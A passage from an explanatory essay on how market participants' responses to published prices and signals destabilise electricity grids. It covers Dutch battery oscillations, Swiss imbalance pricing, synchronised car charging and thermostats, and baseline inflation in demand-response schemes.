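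Over these 15 minutes, the grid has a shortage for eight minutes and a surplus for seven. The operator needs 100 MW of reserves in every minute and has to reverse their direction every two minutes. Because the shortages and surpluses nearly cancel out, the average is a shortage of less than 7 MW, which makes the grid look almost perfectly balanced.

Bruninx and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. As the battery fleet grew, the distribution of one-minute imbalances changed clearly, while the distribution of 15-minute averages barely changed. Settlement uses the averages, so a battery owner pays nothing extra for the minutes in which the battery worsened the imbalance. A verifier who relied on the averages would also miss the problem, because a specification that required the average imbalance to stay within 25 MW would hold throughout on the simplified grid.

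### The Dutch oscillations

TenneT reported swings of this kind on the real Dutch grid in November 2024. In a notice to the market, quoted in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025), it said the reserves were oscillating by up to 1 gigawatt because market parties responded so strongly and quickly to the live data. TenneT warned that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". Countries across continental Europe share one grid frequency, so a large imbalance in any of them disturbs it for all.

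Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal that the Dutch grid operators sent to their regulator in March 2025, describes a morning when the imbalance swung by 1 GW between eight and ten o'clock while four large grid users switched rapidly on and off. Because the four switched at the same time, the operators thought the weather was an unlikely cause. Settlement misses the difference between the one-minute imbalance and the quarter-hour average. According to the proposal, this difference rose from about 40 MW at the end of 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024.

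TenneT explains that the market had become faster than the grid operator's reserves. The automatic reserves can change output by about 20 per cent of their capacity per minute, and batteries, solar parks and wind farms can change theirs much faster. By the time the reserves take effect, the market has already overcorrected, and the reserves then push the grid further in the wrong direction.

On 3 December 2024, TenneT temporarily increased the delay on the live figures from two minutes to five. According to Lips and Lens, it also increased its reserves and redesigned the program that controls the automatic reserves. The grid operators' proposal adds a limit on how fast a unit that responds to the live figures could change its output. The maximum would be 20 per cent of the unit's capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute if its capacity exceeds 500 MW. The limit would not apply when a unit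 follows the operator's instructions or corrects its own party's imbalance.

The operators considered switching off the live figures altogether. They rejected the idea because TenneT would then have to buy more balancing energy, using up flexibility that the grid also needs for other purposes.

Two industry associations, Energy Storage NL and Energie-Nederland, accepted that the oscillations were real but doubted that a speed limit would stop them. They argued that the limit depends on why a unit changed its output, which is hard to prove. No one knew exactly which parties were causing the swings, either. The associations also expected the limit to become less effective as the fleet grew, because 5 GW of batteries limited to 20 per cent per minute could still change their output by 1 GW in one minute. TenneT replied that the swings grow when the market responds faster than the reserves, and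 that the limit would prevent this. That seems right about speed, but a slow fleet can still deliver more than the grid needs. In the Belgian simulation, the size of the fleet was enough to turn the savings into losses.

Dutch imbalance pricing already penalises some overshooting. If TenneT uses reserves in both directions during a quarter hour and the imbalance keeps reversing, it applies two prices instead of one. Parties with a surplus receive the lower price and parties with a shortage pay the higher one, so passive balancing tends to lose money. On extreme days in the operators' data, this rule applied to 75 per cent of settlement periods.

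*aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025), a master's thesis, studied Zonneplan, a company that operates many home batteries together. Zonneplan's revenue from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mostly because charging had become more expensive and partly because of the two-price periods. In the thesis's simulations, the best strategy for offering the same batteries to TenneT as automatic reserve earned more than passive balancing throughout the period from January 2024 to March 2025. That would also help the grid, because the batteries would then follow TenneT's instructions. An association of business energy users told the grid operators that its members were responding less than before because the benefits no longer justified the effort.

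This adaptation helps the operator, but it hadn't solved the problem by February 2025. In the minutes attached to Netbeheer Nederland's proposal, TenneT says the longer delay had brought some improvement, but the swings were still larger than it could manage well.

### What a longer delay does

On the simplified grid above, a delay of five minutes instead of two would not make the swings smaller. The grid would be 100 MW short for five minutes, then 100 MW over for five, then short again. The delay helps only if owners trust the figures less and so respond less. TenneT said it intended this, so it was relying on one performative effect to undo the harm from an earlier one.

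Lips and Lens argue that the longer delay could backfire. They model two firms on a grid like Germany's, which also uses a single imbalance price. A power station fails at the start of a quarter hour and leaves a shortage of 200 MW. Each firm can respond with 150 MW. A firm that responds alone reduces the shortage and gains g, but if both respond, their 300 MW pushes the grid into surplus and each loses l.

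Each firm would like to be the only one that responds. If they cannot coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to respond with a probability p at which the other gains nothing by changing its mind:

(1 − p)·g = p·l, so p = g/(g + l)

The probability that both firms respond, and so overreact together, is p². Under German pricing, when they respond one minute after the failure with fast equipment, the gain g is 0.28 and the loss l is 0.44, in the study's own units, and they overreact together in about 15 per cent of cases. When they respond after ten minutes with slow equipment, g is 0.27 but l is only 0.11, and they overreact together in 50 per cent of cases. They have less reason to hold back because a late overreaction costs them less.

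Lips and Lens also simulated firms that learn from experience, by updating how attractive each option looks after seeing what it earned or would have earned. The firms usually pick the more attractive option but not always. The average chance of a joint overreaction, over many versions of the learning rule, was:

| Response begins after | Speed of equipment (capacity per minute) | German pricing | Dutch pricing |
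|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 400% | 15.6% | 14.3% |
| 1 minute | 20% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| 5 minutes | 400% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| 10 minutes | 400% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 25.5% | 23.1% |

If the firms always chose the option that looked best, the chance fell to 0.5 per cent or less. Nearly always, one firm ended up responding while the other stayed out.

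On these numbers, both of TenneT's measures make a joint overreaction more likely, the delay more so than the speed limit. But the study counts overreactions without measuring their size. Lips and Lens say that slower equipment makes the swings gentler, which may matter more. The firms in their model also know exactly what they stand to gain or lose, so the model leaves out the uncertainty that the longer delay was meant to create. TenneT's report of a modest improvement is weak evidence, since TenneT changed several things at once, but it comes from the actual grid and suggests that the measures helped.

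Lips and Lens conclude that the risk of overreaction is inherent in smart balancing rather than a result of poor implementation. Their set-up makes overreaction hard to avoid, because the two firms together have more capacity than the shortage requires. If each had only 90 MW, both could respond without overshooting. The conclusion is more persuasive for grids where battery capacity already exceeds the usual imbalance, which is increasingly the case.

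### Publishing a price that allows for the response

Elia calculates its provisional price by applying the price formula to the quarter hour so far. This price can be badly wrong if the imbalance changes direction in the last few minutes, and it doesn't account for how battery owners will respond to it. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, a report for the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk, stress the growing importance of price signals that parties can predict and interpret.

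*Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chooses which imbalance price to publish each minute. For each of several candidate prices, it predicts how a group of simulated batteries would respond and adds their response to a forecast of the imbalance. It repeats this for the remaining minutes, which produces a tree of possible futures. The program explores 200 paths through the tree, in about ten seconds on a laptop, and publishes the price it predicts will be closest to the final one.

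They tested it on ten days from the first half of 2023. When the program had perfect information about the future imbalance and the batteries' response, its average error was up to 20.4 per cent lower than that of Elia's method. With a realistic imbalance forecast, but still perfect information about the batteries' response, the reduction was 12.8 per cent.

Most of this gain has little to do with anticipating the batteries' response. Under perfect conditions, the program was 16.9 per cent more accurate even with no batteries. Its average error was lower than Elia's, but its average squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was higher in three of the four perfect-knowledge cases. The program was usually closer to the final price, but its largest errors seem to have been bigger than Elia's.

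With 250 MW of batteries and Elia's method, the grid's imbalance changed direction 1.57 times per quarter hour on average, compared with 0.48 times without batteries. The new program halved this to 0.75, but the average size of the imbalance barely changed, at 119 MW instead of 120. With larger fleets, of up to 2 GW, the imbalance grew under both methods. This agrees with the simulation by Bruninx and colleagues, although the two studies share some authors and both use Belgian data from 2023. Their estimates of how much batteries can save differ. With Elia's method, the best fleet size that Pavirani and colleagues tested was 125 MW, which lowered balancing costs by only about 3 per cent. Their batteries could complete just one cycle a day.

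Pavirani and colleagues tested the program by making it overestimate or underestimate the owners' response. Its accuracy hardly fell as long as it got the direction of the response right. Errors rose sharply when it predicted that the batteries would discharge and they charged instead.

That is reassuring about owners who react more or less strongly than expected, but it doesn't cover owners who adapt. The simulated batteries learned their behaviour from historical prices under Elia's method and did not learn further once the new program was running. Pavirani and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of publishing prices could lead parties to change their strategies.

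In a further test, the program also used the published price to steer the batteries. When it gave some weight to reducing the imbalance, it cut the imbalance by a further 2.8 per cent and made the published prices 14 per cent less accurate. When it ignored accuracy altogether, the average error rose from about €19 to €53 per megawatt-hour. As in the coin example, where the best forecast overstated the odds, the most useful price to publish was not the most accurate one. Here, though, people lose money by believing the published price, and they would probably soon learn to discount it.

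### Switzerland's reform

In January 2026, Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, introduced a single imbalance price. It had previously settled surpluses and shortages at different prices, so a party had little to gain by departing from its schedule in the direction that helped the grid. Swissgrid also began to let trading firms, which have no generators or customers of their own, hold open positions of up to 50 MW. A firm with an open position has bought more electricity than it has sold, or the reverse, and settles the difference at the imbalance price.

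Swissgrid reviewed the first months at a meeting with market participants on 1 June 2026. The slides, Loser (2026), in *Active Balancing Meeting*, count how often the national imbalance exceeded 500 MW between January and April:

| January to April | Imbalances above 500 MW | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 230 | 1,400 MW |
| 2025 | 179 | 838 MW |
| 2026 | 10 | 595 MW |

Swissgrid needed about 40 per cent less balancing energy than in the two previous years, a reduction of roughly 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh). From January to March, it spent €10 million to €20 million less per month on that energy than a year earlier. It attributes about 100 GWh of the reduction to the trading firms, whose positions reduced the average imbalance by 22 per cent in January and 37 per cent in April. About three quarters of the volume they traded in this way reduced the imbalance, and the rest made it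 worse.

These are large effects, and they appeared while solar power, which caused many of the big imbalances in earlier springs, was still growing. But the comparison covers a few months and has no control group, and large imbalances were already becoming rarer in 2025. Swissgrid also improved the program that decides which reserves to use, in preparation for the reform, and says it still needs to rule out other explanations for the lower costs. It calculates the energy it credits to the trading firms by multiplying their average reduction of the imbalance by the hours in the month. This seems to assume that everyone else would have behaved the same way without them.

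The reform has also caused problems. At the same meeting, Swissgrid's Katja Moehring reported that the imbalance now changes direction 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7, and has become harder to predict. Its autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each value follows from the one before, fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Every week, the trading firms' positions add up to unexpected imbalances of more than 150 MW. In one case, these positions worsened an existing imbalance and Swissgrid had to use all of its automatic reserve.

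Still, a change of direction about once an hour is much slower than the Dutch swings. If the Swiss figures are quarter-hour averages, they could hide faster swings, but those would have increased the balancing energy Swissgrid needed, and it needed 40 per cent less.

### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

The most likely reason for the difference is how quickly participants can act on what they learn. A Dutch battery can reverse within seconds of a new figure. A Swiss trading firm takes its position through a schedule made up of 15-minute blocks, so it cannot switch direction from one minute to the next. Nor does it see the final price until the 14th working day after the end of the month. Its own forecast has to guide it, and different firms make different forecasts, whereas every battery that follows a live price receives the same figure at the same moment. (Household devices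 can fall into step in a similar way, as the next section describes.)

The outcome also depends on how much capacity responds. In the Belgian simulation, the same batteries with the same rules saved money at 200 MW and lost money at 450 MW. The Swiss trading firms' largest combined shortage rose from 165 MW in January to 437 MW in April, almost three quarters of the largest national imbalance in those four months.

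The form of the price seems to matter less. The oscillations occurred in the Netherlands, even though Dutch pricing penalises overshooting and Swiss pricing does not. All three Belgian formulas produced the same rise in costs.

Swissgrid can also see who holds which position, because the firms submit their schedules to it. TenneT struggled to identify who was responding. From July 2026, Swissgrid planned to score each participant every month by

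(V/1000) × [(Sₜ − 0.5) + (Sᵥ − 0.5)]

where V is the volume of its open positions in megawatt-hours, Sₜ is the share of quarter hours in which it helped the grid, and Sᵥ is the share of its volume that helped. Firms with persistently negative scores could lose the right to take open positions for 3 to 12 months. The scoring cannot explain the good results up to April, since it had not begun. It might also miss the Dutch problem, because it judges whole quarter hours, and a battery that swings back and forth within them could still score well.

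Swissgrid plans to publish the firms' combined position as well, which could help them avoid crowding onto the same side. Lips and Lens similarly recommend giving firms a way to communicate. TenneT had considered showing its own market the imbalance without delay, and agreed that parties might then restrain themselves. It decided against this because some might deliberately create imbalances to profit from them, a form of gaming that a later section covers.

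A guarantee would need a limit on the total response, and none of these measures sets one. About 60 Swiss trading firms may hold open positions, and Loser puts their combined potential at around 2,000 MW, more than three times the largest imbalance of early 2026. Only about 20 of them actively help to balance the grid so far. A proof that covered everything the rules allow would have to include the case in which all 60 take the wrong side at once. Swissgrid's good results so far depend on this not happening, and the 50 MW limit does not prevent it.

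## Household devices that respond at the same moment

Commercial batteries act at the same time when they follow the same live price. Household devices are much smaller, but the networks that serve them depend even more on the devices not acting together. The cables and transformer in a street could not supply every heater, oven and car charger at once. Engineers size this equipment for less than that combined demand because independent devices produce a fairly smooth total, an effect called load diversity.

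If 1,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts (kW) are each on for 20 per cent of the time, at moments unrelated to the others, on average 200 are on and draw 1,400 kW. The standard deviation of the total is 89 kW, so it rarely goes above 1,600 kW. If every owner instead sets the charger to start at midnight, the total jumps to 7,000 kW, although the cars use no more energy over the day. In small groups, the total varies more relative to its average, even when the chargers' timing is unrelated. Ten such chargers draw 14 kW on average, but at least double that for about 12 per cent of the time.

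Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, explain the effect with a sizing rule from the 1960s. The capacity that a transformer needs is the sum, over all its customers, of

q + λKσ

where q is a customer's average demand, σ is how much that demand varies, λ is a safety margin, and K measures how far the customer's variations coincide with those of the group. Each charger in the example has a q of 1.4 kW and a σ of 2.8 kW. For 1,000 independent chargers K is about 0.03, and with λ at 2 the rule gives 1,577 kW. If the chargers all switch on and off together, K is 1 and the rule gives 7,000 kW. A signal that leaves everyone's consumption unchanged can thus more than quadruple the capacity needed, just by raising K.

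### Thermostats and cheap-rate periods

Devices can synchronise just by following the clock. A thermostat that holds a steady temperature switches the heating on and off in cycles, which are unrelated from home to home. But if many owners schedule a warmer setting for 6 am, their heaters all start together and run until the homes are warm. Lee and Zhang studied this in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022). According to Slashdot's summary of their work, *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022), demand peaks at 6:05 am and the schedules raise peak demand by nearly 50 per cent.

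The data came from volunteers who owned one brand of thermostat, so the sample may not be typical. Zhang told the trade publication Utility Dive that the problem had not yet occurred because few homes had electric heat pumps. But about 40 per cent of American households already had such thermostats in 2022, as Rives (2022) reported for S&P Global.

Bailey and colleagues recruited the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, and randomly assigned them to three groups in July 2023. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 am and 2 pm or between 10 pm and 6 am, which cut the variable price of their electricity by about 19 per cent. The second group earned the same reward at any hour but let an app decide when to charge, as long as each car was ready by the time its owner had chosen. The third group carried on as before.

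Few streets in Alberta had enough electric cars to overload a transformer, so the researchers simulated them. They placed cars from the same group on "virtual transformers" of ten households, gave each transformer a capacity of 12 to 24 kW for the day, and added the typical demand of ten homes. The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening as intended, but it also bunched the charging together. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a review of 44 studies of price-driven charging, reports that off-peak capacity violations rose by 133 per cent and total violations more than doubled. The app, which charged the cars on each transformer in turn, halved the violations.

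The number of violations is a poor guide to how often they would occur on a real street, because the researchers deliberately made tight capacities more common. The comparison between groups is more reliable because assignment was random. Owners overrode the app in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but 20 of the 70 cars in the app group left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 in the off-peak group. Bailey and colleagues think software faults explain much of this, though they can't rule out dissatisfaction.

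Most other field studies in Hirth's review had similar results. In a randomised Dutch trial with 600 households, one group paid a fee for drawing more than 5 kW between 5 pm and 2 am. That group moved its charging to after 2 am, and among clusters of ten households the new violations outnumbered those the fee prevented. In Danish meter data, which include a residential substation in April 2025, 76 per cent of overloads occurred in the cheap night hours, with loads up to 50 per cent above a transformer's rating. In an experiment at public charging stations in Utrecht, however, the share of time with congestion fell from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent. The operator followed wholesale prices plus a network charge that depended on the transformer's load, and limited how much charging could move into the cheapest tiers.

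As with the Belgian batteries, the effect depends on how many people respond. *Prosumer Synchronisation Risk* (2026) simulates Bern, Switzerland, with different shares of customers on time-varying tariffs. The load became flatter at 30 and 70 per cent, but at 100 per cent a new peak appeared at the start of the cheap period. A successful trial with a third of customers would therefore have been a poor predictor of the full scheme's effect.

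Charging demand is also spread out because drivers do not all plug in every night, but this too can change. Hirth's review includes a simulation of Frederiksberg, in Denmark, in which home charging starts at midnight. Total peak demand rises by less than 32 per cent if drivers plug in on different days, but by 183 to 215 per cent if they all charge on the same day. A Norwegian simulation, calibrated on about 28,000 charging sessions, suggests that hourly prices could lead more drivers to charge on the same nights. With 100 cars and a flat price, at most 20 per cent of charging capacity was in use at once. Under hourly prices this rose to 31 per cent as the chargers reacted to the price, and to 46 to 54 per cent when drivers also adapted by saving their charging for the cheapest nights.

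### Prices that rise when people respond

A cheap-rate period starts at the same time regardless of how many cars are set to charge then. Under real-time pricing, however, the price households pay follows the wholesale market, so their response to one price affects the next. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) show in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* that this creates a feedback loop, and they examine when it is stable.

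In the simplest version of their model, the operator forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of the last unit of supply needed to meet that forecast. Consumers see the price and decide how much to use, and their decision becomes the next forecast. If S(p) is the supply that producers offer at price p, and D(p) is what consumers use at that price, then

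S(p(next)) = D(p(now))

The outcome depends on two elasticities, the percentage changes in supply and in demand for each 1 per cent change in price. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and that of demand is 0.4. A price 10 per cent above its balance point reduces demand by about 4 per cent. The operator plans for that lower demand, and the next price is about 8 per cent too low. The next two errors are roughly 6.4 and 5.1 per cent, and they keep shrinking. If the elasticity of demand is 0.6, the errors grow instead, from 10 to 12 to 14.4 per cent. The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity plays the same role as g in the 100 MW example. Investment raises this ratio, as it raised g, because storage and automatic devices make demand more responsive.

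Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if this ratio stays below 1 at every price. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples the ratio reaches 2, but they can still prove stability using a modified definition of elasticity, because enough of the demand does not respond to price. They also show that volatility can increase while the market is still stable. Their upper bound on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest value of the ratio, so the bound is five times larger at 0.9 than at 0.5.

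They then simulated a day of five-minute prices. The market was 51 times as volatile as one without real-time pricing when nearly all demand responded, and 2.3 times as volatile when about 30 per cent did. The two cases also used different cost curves, but further runs that changed only the share of responsive demand showed the same tendency. Letting the operator forecast from several past intervals helped little. In their simulations, these forecasts could not stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

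Consumers in this model use less when the price is high and do not make up for it later. In *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016) added consumers who consider past prices and their own past use. The market could then be stable over a wider range if departing from normal consumption was costly enough for these consumers.

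Hirth reaches a much more reassuring conclusion about the same feedback. He simulated 100 German households, 50 of them with a car that charges at up to 11 kW and can sell power back. Without those cars, peak demand, averaged over the busiest 1 per cent of hours, was 143 kW. When Hirth held prices at their recorded 2025 values, the cars all charged in the cheapest hours. Fifty cars at full power draw 550 kW, and the peak rose by 260 per cent, even after he adjusted for the households using 18 per cent more electricity. When he let the price in each hour rise with national demand, the cheapest hours became more expensive, charging spread across more hours, and the peak rose by only 5 per cent. Of the 38 simulations in his review, 34 had fixed prices in advance. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) criticises studies of home batteries for the same assumption.

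The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hirth directly calculates the equilibrium, a set of prices at which no car owner would want to change anything. Roozbehani and colleagues ask whether a market that starts elsewhere will reach that equilibrium. In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, too, a stable point can exist without retraining converging to it. Germany's day-ahead market sets prices for the whole next day at once, so it need not overshoot every five minutes, but retailers have to predict how their customers' cars will respond. Hirth assumes that they predict this correctly, but notes that, anecdotally, today's retailers do not. If retailers expected cars to charge tomorrow in the same hours as today, those hours would become expensive, the cars would switch to other hours, and the forecast would always be one day behind.

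A street's protection also depends on cars elsewhere, because the national price rises in response to charging all over Germany. When Hirth put the cars in only a quarter of the country's neighbourhoods, the price moved less and the local peak rose by 78 per cent. The operator of one transformer would therefore need to know how many cars there were elsewhere before basing a guarantee on the 5 per cent figure. The price feedback does nothing for customers whose cheap-rate periods are fixed.

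### The rebound after a demand-response event

Operators can also signal devices to switch off for a while, called a demand-response event, and the devices may synchronise when they come back on. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) simulates a large group of thermostat-controlled cooling devices that draw a steady 60 megawatts (MW). After the operator turns them all off for ten minutes and hands control back, demand rises above 100 MW.

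During the ten minutes, many rooms warm past the temperature at which their thermostats would have started the cooling, so more devices switch on at the end of the event than were running before it. Because these devices start together, they reach their lower temperature limits and stop at similar times, and demand keeps oscillating. A test that measured only the ten minutes would record a perfect reduction of 60 MW. A guarantee can cover the event only if the world model includes room temperatures, which a grid operator doesn't normally see.

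### Britain's random delay

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which came into force in England, Wales and Scotland on 30 June 2022, address synchronised starts by requiring a random delay in each charge point. Before starting to charge or changing its rate, a charge point must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. The delay does not apply if the owner or user has overridden it, if an equivalent delay has already been applied, or if the charge point is providing a rapid-response service to the grid.

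Suppose the 1,000 chargers of 7 kW all aim to start at midnight and each needs two hours, roughly the time needed to recharge after a typical driver's 30 miles a day, according to Kiowa County Press. Without the delay, demand jumps by 7,000 kW at once. With it, demand climbs by about 700 kW a minute, which gives power stations and reserves time to adjust. But by ten past midnight every charger is on, and demand stays at 7,000 kW until two o'clock. Even with a 30-minute delay, every charger would be running for an hour and a half. The peak falls only if the starting times are spread over a longer period than each charge takes. If they were spread over six hours, about a third of the chargers would run at any moment and the peak would be about 2,300 kW.

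The delay therefore protects the national grid against a sudden step in demand more than it protects the local transformer. Bailey and colleagues note that transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, but that sustained or frequent overloading wears them out. A wider random delay can help them. Hirth reviews a simulation of ten American networks in which cars that started charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the residential peak by 20 per cent, while randomised starts lowered it by 5 per cent.

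The delay rule makes verification easier than a price does, because an engineer can calculate the steepest rise in demand from the number of chargers and the length of the delay, without predicting what their owners want. That holds only while owners leave the delay on. Some have a reason to turn it off, because on a tariff that changes every half hour, an average delay of five minutes uses up a sixth of a cheap slot. The regulations also provide for default charging hours and define the weekday evening peak as 4 pm to 10 pm. If many owners keep a default that begins at 10 pm, the default becomes the shared signal, and a ten-minute delay leaves almost all of the resulting peak in place.

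### Forecasts that move the peak

In Texas, large customers pay for the transmission network according to their demand in four 15-minute intervals, the busiest in each month from June to September. Nobody knows which intervals they are until the month is over. Britain's former Triad charges worked similarly, using three half-hours each winter. A customer who correctly guesses the peak and shuts down for it can save a lot of money, so customers want forecasts. Vistra's *Using Less to Save More With 4 Coincident Peak* describes a free service from a Texas electricity retailer that emails customers the day before a likely peak and again on the day.

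Such a forecast can defeat itself. In this invented example, customers can together cut 2 gigawatts (GW), and each can stop for only one of two hours:

| Response | Demand at 4 pm (GW) | Demand at 5 pm (GW) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 79 | 4 pm |
| All cut at 4 pm | 78 | 79 | 5 pm |
| All cut at 5 pm | 80 | 77 | 4 pm |
| 1.5 GW at 4 pm, 0.5 GW at 5 pm | 78.5 | 78.5 | Equal |

If everyone believes a forecast that demand will peak at 4 pm, the peak moves to 5 pm, and if everyone believes a 5 pm forecast, it stays at 4 pm. Either forecast is wrong once published, as on the road where drivers avoid whatever congestion they expect. The last row has the lowest peak, but a forecaster could produce it only by telling some customers to expect the peak at one hour and the rest at the other.

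The forecast fails in this example because customers can cut more than the 1 GW that separates the two hours. Such failures were probably unusual in Texas for years. Zarnikau and Thal (2013), in *The response of large industrial energy consumers*, found that the largest industrial users reduced their consumption by up to 4 per cent. They normally held the cut for two or three hours because they did not know which interval would count. A cut that covers all the likely hours leaves their ranking by demand unchanged. According to Vistra, 95 per cent of the peak intervals since 2012 fell between 4 and 5 pm on weekdays, so the peak can't have moved far very often.

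Predicting the monthly peak seems to be getting harder. ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, dated the June 2024 peak to Sunday 30 June, though the date alone does not show whether customers' avoidance or the weather was responsible. *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, by the data company Grid Status, attributes part of the recent difficulty to batteries and highly flexible loads. ERCOT's *4-CP Peak Determination* (2024) warned market participants that the live load includes power that batteries draw to charge, which the calculation of the four peaks leaves out. Customers who watch the live figures may therefore find that the interval with the highest load is not the one that sets their bill.

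Even a correct forecast would not make the response useful to the grid in every shortage. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) reports a consultancy's finding that the four-peak charge drives most demand response in Texas but does not match the highest peaks in net load, the demand that remains after wind and solar power. Customers cut their use in the hours that determine their bills, but the grid may need those cuts more in other hours. A new charge would change which hours customers avoid. NRG (2025), a power company commenting on the rules, notes that a Texas law, Senate Bill 6, directs the state's regulator to re-examine the method.

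## Customers who raise the baseline they are paid to undercut

Many demand-response schemes pay customers to use less electricity than usual for a few hours. The meter shows what a customer used during such an event, but nobody can meter what the customer would have used without it. The operator has to estimate that figure, called the baseline, and pays

price × (baseline − metered use)

Most schemes calculate the baseline from the customer's own recent use. *Money for Nothing?* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) gives the formula used by PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States. For each hour of a weekday event, PJM averaged the four highest readings from the same hour on the five most recent weekdays without an event. It left out event days because the customer's cuts on those days would have lowered the baseline.

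A customer can therefore earn more in two ways, by using less during the event or by using more beforehand.

### A plant that earns money for 2 MW

Suppose a plant normally uses 10 MW. On each of the five days that set its baseline, it runs at 12 MW during the four hours when events usually occur, so its baseline becomes 12 MW. When an event comes, the plant goes back to 10 MW, and the operator pays for a 2 MW reduction even though the plant is using as much power as it normally does.

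If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, the 40 extra megawatt-hours cost the plant $3,200. At an event price of $200 per megawatt-hour, each four-hour event pays the plant $1,600 for 8 megawatt-hours. The baseline stays at 12 MW through a run of consecutive events because event days don't count towards it, so the plant recovers its money after two events and the payments from the third onwards are profit.

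Now suppose a controller uses the payment records to learn how much reduction it can call on. Of its 100 plants, each with a recorded reduction of 2 MW, 40 have inflated their baselines in this way. In a small shortage, the controller calls on ten typical plants, predicts a reduction of 20 MW and gets 12 MW. Other reserves easily cover the missing 8 MW. In a severe shortage, it calls on all 100 plants, predicts 200 MW and gets 120 MW. It is now 80 MW short, and the other reserves are already in use.

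As with the battery fleet's records, more data would only make the controller more confident in the wrong number. A plant that does nothing during events is always credited with its 2 MW, so it looks more reliable than a plant that has to stop a machine. The error does show up in the grid's total load, but on a grid with 40,000 MW of demand, 80 MW is 0.2 per cent, which is easily lost in ordinary forecast error.

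Weather can cause the opposite error. Chen and Kleit expect baselines to understate normal use in expensive peak hours, when demand is higher than on the days that set the baseline. If an office's baseline from milder days is 10 MW, it gets no credit for cutting its use from 12 MW to 10 MW on a very hot day. On the hottest days, the operator therefore misses some real reductions and records others that didn't happen, and it can't assume that these errors cancel out.

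The effect of a call also depends on how the plant runs on other days. If it returns to 10 MW for good once its baseline is set, a call changes nothing. If it runs at 12 MW on every day without an event, a call lowers its use by 2 MW, but only because the scheme had raised it by 2 MW. A controller trained on meter readings would correctly predict the effect of a call without helping the grid.

### The Anaheim experiment

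Something like the second pattern appeared among households in Anaheim, California. *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, by the economist Frank Wolak, analyses an experiment that involved 123 customers of the city's utility from 1 June to 14 October 2005. On certain days the utility declared a critical peak and paid a rebate to households in the treatment group that used less than a reference level during the peak hours. A control group was not offered the rebate.

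Wolak estimated that the treatment group used 12 per cent less than the control group in those hours, and that the effect was larger on hotter days. He found no significant difference between the groups on the day before or after an event, so the households do not seem to have moved their consumption to neighbouring days. But the utility paid rebates for almost seven times the reduction he estimated, so each kilowatt-hour that households really saved cost it almost seven times the rebate per kilowatt-hour.

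Wolak attributes the gap to an overly generous reference level, which can occur without gaming. Suppose a household's peak use is 8 kilowatt-hours on half of all days and 12 on the other half, for reasons unrelated to events. With a reference level of 10, it earns a rebate for 2 kilowatt-hours at about half of events. If the utility doesn't charge it for exceeding 10 at the others, the household is paid for an average of 1 kilowatt-hour per event without changing its use.

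Another of his findings is harder to explain by chance. Much of the estimated reduction came from the treatment group using more on days without an event. His method adjusts for each customer's usual use, so it partly measures how far use on event days fell below use on that customer's other days. If the rebate led a household to use 106 units instead of 100 on ordinary days and 94 during events, the measured fall would be about 11 per cent, but the household would have used only 6 per cent less than without the scheme. The 12 per cent may therefore also be too high, although the sample was small and the households could have had other reasons for using more on ordinary days.

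### Baselines that rose with experience

Chen and Kleit looked for inflated baselines among 71 colleges, hospitals, businesses and other customers that sold load reductions to PJM in the Philadelphia area between January 2010 and August 2011. The average baseline rose by 15 per cent, while the area's peak load rose by only 1 to 2 per cent.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, since many small participants left during the first winter and that alone would raise the average. A better test follows each participant over time, and it found that 1,000 more hours in events went with a baseline about 0.9 MW higher, against an average baseline of 11.8 MW. Comparing participants with one another gives a figure ten times as large, probably because big customers took part more often. The smaller estimate could still include ordinary business growth. Chen and Kleit also had no readings from the hours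 without events, so they could not observe anyone raising consumption.

A customer can inflate its baseline without using any extra electricity. In Chen and Kleit's example, a ship factory uses 100 MW to make steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, and 60 MW to assemble ships from Wednesday to Friday. It offers a 40 MW reduction at a low price on every assembly day. Those become event days, so only Mondays and Tuesdays count towards the baseline, and the factory gets paid for following its usual timetable.

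Such a customer might also offer reductions just after a hot spell, when its baseline is still high but its use has already fallen. Prices are usually low on those days, so a customer responding to prices would have little reason to take part. Chen and Kleit report that experienced participants still offered reductions then, and conclude that baselines become less trustworthy as customers learn how the scheme works. This is adaptation in the sense used earlier, and a pilot with newcomers would miss most of it. PJM strengthened the incentive in April 2012, after Chen and Kleit's data end, by raising its payments for reductions.

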